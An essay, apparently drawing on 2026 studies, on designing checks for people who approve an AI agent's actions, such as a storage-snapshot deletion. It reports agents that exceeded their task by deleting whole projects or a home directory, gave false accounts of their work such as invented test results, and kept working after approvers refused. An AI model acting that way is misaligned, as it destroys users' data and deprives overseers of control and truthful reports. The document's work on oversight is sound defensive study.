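A clear account of an agent's work may make an approver more confident in a decision, whether or not the decision is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

In the first, participants followed the agent's work through its ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. Many missed small errors that ruined the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant ordered pizza with two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two.

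The researchers then tried several ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably, but an agent can do that and still misread a price.

For the last study, the researchers built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it than with the ordinary display, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These estimates are very imprecise because the study had only 12 participants, but the combination is worrying.

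A clearer display doesn't always have this effect. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, approvers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence statement than with the log. However, no approvers saw a false statement, so the experiment couldn't test whether one would mislead them. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing what approvers do when the statement is wrong or incomplete.

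### Is it better to show the consequence or ask about it?

A statement on the screen helps only people who read it. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent and saw their attention fade as it worked. The title quotes one engineer's reaction to a screenful of the agent's output. Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the finished program contained. Four people are too few to show how common this is, but a single sentence above the "Allow" button has a better chance of being read than pages of text.

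Even so, approvers who were shown such a sentence let through 29 of 120 harmful requests. Some may not have read it, and others may have read it without noticing that it conflicted with the user's instruction. Asking approvers what the attachment contains could distinguish these cases. An approver who can't answer has missed the sentence, while one who answers correctly and still approves has misjudged the rule.

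Some direct evidence favours asking. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which an AI system assessed the logic of what people were reading. People judged the logic more accurately when the system phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained the assessment. This suggests that a question can make people use information they would otherwise passively accept. But an approver may need facts that aren't on the screen, whereas people can often judge an argument from its wording alone.

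A more basic objection to consequence questions is that marking the answers requires a program that can determine what the action will do. If that program is also given the user's prohibitions, it can block forbidden actions without asking anyone. In Hossain and colleagues' test, letting their program block suspicious actions cut the number of harmful actions an agent carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs. The number of legitimate tasks it finished fell only from 104 to 100.

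The objection is strong when the user has already set a clear rule, such as sending only summary totals. It is weaker when nobody has, because a program may be able to work out what an action will do but not whether anyone would mind. Without the user's instructions to compare against, the same program caught only 30 of the 80 harmful cases that depended on earlier steps, instead of 69, and raised three times as many false alarms.

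In the storage example, a program could in principle detect that some of the old snapshots hold records that exist nowhere else. It should then show this to the approver, because making her guess would only add a chance of error. The program can't determine from the files whether the company still needs those records. That question is worth asking her, even though the program can't grade her answer.

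## How should a check be built for someone approving an agent's action?

The right check depends on which mistake would do the damage. If the agent may have picked the wrong target, the approver should enter the target from a source the agent didn't supply. If she might overlook an effect of the action, she should answer a question about its consequences. If she might misread the request's purpose or scope, she should paraphrase it. Nobody seems to have tested these checks together on people approving an agent's actions, so the case for combining them rests on separate evidence about each one. Using all three would also take too long for most requests, so a company has to choose carefully which requests need them.

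### Matching the check to the mistake

The 290 file-damage reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* give some idea of what agents get wrong. In 76 of them, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50, the agent did more than the task required. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. In 27, the agent used a tool incorrectly. Some reports belong to more than one of these groups.

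A paraphrase can expose a wrong goal or an excessive scope if the person reading it knows the original task. An approver who writes "it's deleting last year's files" may not notice the mistake, but a colleague who remembers that the task was to archive the files will.

An agent that uses a tool incorrectly can act on the wrong target. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. Having an approver retype "~" from the request would not have caught the mistake, since it would have matched the command exactly. To catch it, the approver would have to enter the file's full location from her own file browser, and a program would have to compare that with the location the command would delete.

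The user can also miss an effect of an action when its goal, scope and target are all as they intended, as in the storage example. A consequence question checks whether the user has noticed that effect.

### The three checks for the snapshot request

Before the approver sees the storage request, a program could query the storage system for the snapshots the command would delete, then compare their contents with the live database and the remaining snapshots. It should display the result above the buttons, in this case that the customer's January records exist only in the snapshots to be deleted. The table shows how the checks might then work.

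| Check | What the approver has to do | Good answer | Near miss | What she sees after the near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent entry | Enter the store and the cut-off from the company's instructions to the agent | prod-eu, 90 days | prod-us, 90 days | "The store you entered doesn't match the command. Please check the instructions." |
| Consequence question | Say where the company could find the customer's January records after this deletion | Nowhere | "In a backup" | "The only backups with these records are on the list for deletion." A new question follows. |
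| Paraphrase | Explain what will happen to the snapshots and why | "We're permanently deleting every EU production backup older than 90 days, to cut storage costs" | "We're moving old backups out to save money" | A colleague asks, "Could we get them back next week?" |

If the approver enters the wrong store, the error message doesn't reveal which store is in the command, because she could just copy it. She should reread the instructions. If they still don't match the command, the agent has probably made the mistake and she should refuse the request.

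Independent entry can also expose vague instructions. If the company had written "three months" instead of "90 days", the approver would have no exact number of days to enter. On 15 June, a 90-day cut-off falls on 17 March and a three-month cut-off falls on 15 March, so someone would have to decide how to treat the snapshots from the two days in between.

The consequence question checks whether the approver has understood the finding on the screen. The agent wants to delete the backups, so "In a backup" is a tempting but wrong answer. After correcting her, the program should ask a new question about the same point, such as "If the customer disputes a January invoice in July, what could we check it against?"

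A program could run the same comparison for every deletion, so nobody would have to suspect in advance that this customer's records were at risk. When the program can't read a snapshot, it should report that the contents are unknown, because treating the snapshot as empty would be the worst error.

An approver who answers everything correctly still has to decide whether losing the records matters, so the last question could be "Who has agreed that we no longer need these records?" The answer has to name someone a colleague can phone. If nobody has agreed, the approver should refuse the request or have the agent leave those snapshots out.

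Her refusal should protect those snapshots from any command, because an agent may try another way of doing the same thing. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting their limits.

### Where the right answers come from

The questions and correct answers have to come from a record that the agent didn't write, because an approver can accurately paraphrase a false description. Suppose the agent says it will delete snapshots from a test store, but its command targets prod-eu, a production store. If the approver's answers are marked against the agent's description, she can pass every check and still approve the wrong deletion.

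Agents are often unreliable about their own actions. In 68% of the file-damage reports where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. These accounts came after the damage, but there is little reason to trust an agent's description more before it acts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their behaviour. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

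A marker needs the user's instructions as the user wrote them to judge whether an action fits the task. In 28 of the 290 reports, the agent had lost an instruction, for instance because its software had shortened the history of a long session. Such an agent could unintentionally omit the rule it was about to break when summarising its task.

The marker also needs to know what the action will do, which the text of the command may not show. The researchers who collected the reports built YoloFS, a filesystem (the software that stores and retrieves files) that records the effects directly. It lets a command run but holds its changes apart from the real files. The user sees a list of what the command has added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to apply those changes to the real files. The agent can't make that decision.

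In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, but YoloFS still held them back for the user to review. A person's understanding would matter most in cases like these. The list of actual changes would be a reliable way to check their answers to questions, which might include "Which files outside the project has this command changed?"

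This kind of record covers only files on the user's machine, so a request to delete snapshots from a remote store would need the storage system's own list. It also can't undo some actions, such as an agent reading a password, so YoloFS blocks access to sensitive files until the user allows it.

### Who should mark the answers?

A program with a fixed answer key can mark answers about the store and the cut-off, and answers to any consequence question with only a few possible answers. It marks immediately and applies the same standard to everyone. It can't mark a paraphrase properly, because a search for "delete" and "prod-eu" would accept "this won't delete anything from prod-eu".

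A colleague can check the approver's paraphrase of the action and ask about anything unclear. This takes a second person's time, and the colleague has to look at the record of the action as well as the paraphrase. If both people have read only the agent's description, the colleague will probably accept a paraphrase that repeats a mistake in that description. Colleagues who check each other's requests all day may also become lenient.

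A language model is always available to mark answers, but it needs careful instructions. For the Explanation Gate, Sankaranarayanan chose a marker from a different company's family of models, because a model can favour its own style of writing. Sankaranarayanan also told the marker to ignore any instructions in the programmer's answer, such as one to award full marks.

A language model's checks can also be inconsistent. *Uncovering Code Insights* (2025) describes a system that writes explanations of code for junior developers and uses a language model to check them. Simply asking the model to judge an explanation gave inconsistent results. The researchers then had it list the explanation's factual claims and check each one against the code and the project's records.

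The same method could help with an approver's explanation. "We're moving old backups out to save money" contains three claims: the backups are old, they will move somewhere else, and the purpose is to save money. The record contradicts the second claim. But the explanation from the original storage example, "it clears out old backups to save money", contains no false claim, so it would pass even though it leaves out that nobody can get the backups back. The marker therefore also needs a list of points that the explanation must include, and somebody has to write a list for each kind of action.

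For an action that can't be undone, the approver's answers about the target and the consequence should be checked against a fixed answer key, and a colleague should judge the paraphrase. A language model could ask the first follow-up questions, but the colleague should be able to overrule it. Otherwise an approver who understands the request but writes poor English could be unable to approve it.

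### When an AI writes the approver's explanation

An approver can paste the request into a chatbot and ask for an explanation that sounds like her. The result would probably pass a check graded by a language model. Blocking paste would not prevent this, because she could retype the chatbot's answer, and she would then be copying instead of paraphrasing.

How much this matters depends on the check. If an AI assistant looks up the store in the company's instructions, the comparison can still catch a wrong target, because the entry comes from a separate source. It would fail if the assistant took the name from the agent's request. But a paraphrase written by an assistant is no evidence that the approver has understood.

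A short conversation is harder to hand over to a chatbot. A colleague might ask, "What would you tell the customer if they rang tomorrow?" Someone who has understood the deletion can answer in a few seconds. The approver could still use an AI to help her read a long command beforehand, as long as she answers the colleague herself. This is more realistic than banning help altogether.

### How often people face requests, and what they do with them

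Most approval requests give people little to understand. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of those in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask "Allow this action?" without any context.

*Let the Agent Do It?* asked 107 software practitioners how they handle requests to approve an agent's actions, and allowed more than one answer. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. People may well exaggerate their care in a survey, so practitioners could be less careful than these figures suggest.

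One interviewee said that reading everything would defeat the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The same study cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests may deserve approval.

The simulation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* provides better evidence of mistakes. In one group, 34 people who didn't work in software approved or refused each of an agent's 18 actions during an imaginary day. They took an average of 142 seconds for all 18 actions, or about eight seconds per action. They approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, and 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. They had no real files to lose,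 which may have made them less cautious.

Many harmful actions never reach an approver. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 file-damage reports, but in 80 of those the approvals were automatic. Better questions would not have helped those users unless the software had overridden the automatic setting to ask them.

### How much time would the checks take?

The Explanation Gate took programmers about 2.15 minutes each time. The table compares that with the eight seconds that people took in the simulation.

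| Requests per day | At 8 seconds each | At 2.15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 minutes | 3 hours 35 minutes |
| 16 | 2 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 3 | 24 seconds | 6 minutes |

The row for 16 requests shows what might remain of 100 if the agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can act without asking. Anthropic reports that approving sandboxed actions automatically cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. The remaining requests would probably be the riskier ones, but they may not all deserve two minutes.

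These times are only a rough guide. An engineer may explain a deletion faster than novices explain code, but might also have to find the company's instructions and read a list of snapshots.

The check is more likely to be worth the time if harmful requests are common. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, approvers let through 40% of the harmful ones, and the check halves that share. The company would need 5,000 checks, or about 180 hours of work, to prevent one harmful approval. If one request in 20 were harmful, it would need only 100 checks, or less than four hours. The halving is a guess, because no experiment has measured how much a check would reduce these mistakes.

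Spending 180 hours would be absurd for changes that anyone can reverse, but it might be justified to prevent the permanent loss of a customer's records. The full check therefore makes sense only for rare actions that could do serious harm and are hard to undo, such as deleting the last copy of some data, sending confidential files outside the company or giving someone administrator access. A payment to a new supplier may need only the account number from the contract, which takes far less time. Reading harmless files or editing code that has a saved earlier version should need no check of understanding.

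Practitioners already seem to divide requests in roughly this way. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone and possibly requiring extra confirmation when it can't. Among the file-damage reports with a known outcome, 40% describe at least some permanent data loss or another irreversible effect.

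The agent shouldn't decide which of its own actions need a check, because it could mistake a dangerous deletion for a routine one. A separate program can decide, but it will make mistakes too. One such program, by the same author as the simulation, sorts tools by their likely consequences, using only their names, descriptions and input formats. When a simulated rule banned one kind of action, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

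### The case against requiring a check

People may switch off a check that wastes their time, which would leave them with less protection than an ordinary "Allow" button provides. Some users in the file-damage reports had turned on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of requests per session. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

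A company could reduce this risk by removing approval requests for harmless actions when it introduces a longer check for dangerous ones. Approvers might accept six minutes of questions a day if they no longer had to click every ten seconds. Where a mistake would harm customers or colleagues, no single approver should be able to turn the check off.

Stock answers are a harder problem. Someone who approves a similar deletion every week will soon have a paragraph ready to paste. Consequence questions can fail in the same way. If the answer to "What will we lose for good?" is nearly always "nothing", people will learn to type that without looking. The program could ask this question only when its record shows that something will be lost, so that "nothing" is always wrong. The question would then also serve as a warning. But when it doesn't appear, approvers may assume the action is safe, even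 if the program has missed something.

Experienced engineers may also resent having to prove that they understand their own work. Most people who used the Explanation Gate found it annoying at first, but one novice said it made them realise that "I didn't actually know why the state was updating". As in teach-back, polite wording can reduce resentment, though it won't make a pointless question worthwhile. After a wrong answer, the check could respond with "This request doesn't make clear what happens to the January records" instead of "Incorrect, try again", so that it blames the request rather than the approver.

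After a disaster, a company could also shift blame to the approver by citing her correct answers as proof that she had accepted the risk. Mitchell and colleagues argue that responsibility for overseeing agents already falls almost entirely on users, who have few means of doing it well. To be fair to the approver, the company should keep a copy of everything the screen showed, including anything the program failed to find.

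The best alternative is to limit what the agent can do. If the storage system blocked the deletion of any snapshot containing the only copy of a record, the January records would survive even if the approver misunderstood the request. Letting people undo changes, as YoloFS does, also helps. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as those with ordinary protections, and users answered fewer requests. A company should use a limit or an undo feature wherever one would prevent the harm, before it tests its staff.

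Such limits don't remove the need for judgment. Sandboxes that didn't suit the work were a factor in 41 of the file-damage reports. Some blocked legitimate tasks, which encouraged users to disable them. Even a working sandbox can't protect the files inside it.

Setting rules in advance can also work poorly. In the simulation, another group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. The share of the agent's overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action. Some of the difference may come from who was in each group, because the study assigned its later recruits only to the group with rules. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unwanted actions they covered, but people chose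 "never" for only 16 of the 140 rules.

People who rarely have to intervene may also lose the skill to do it well. Mitchell and colleagues trace this worry to Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a system does automatically, the less prepared its operator is when something goes wrong. They recommend adding deliberate pauses at important moments and rotating the people who oversee agents. Their position paper draws on other people's research and doesn't test these remedies. An occasional demanding check might keep approvers in practice, but it would be a poor substitute for sometimes doing the work themselves.
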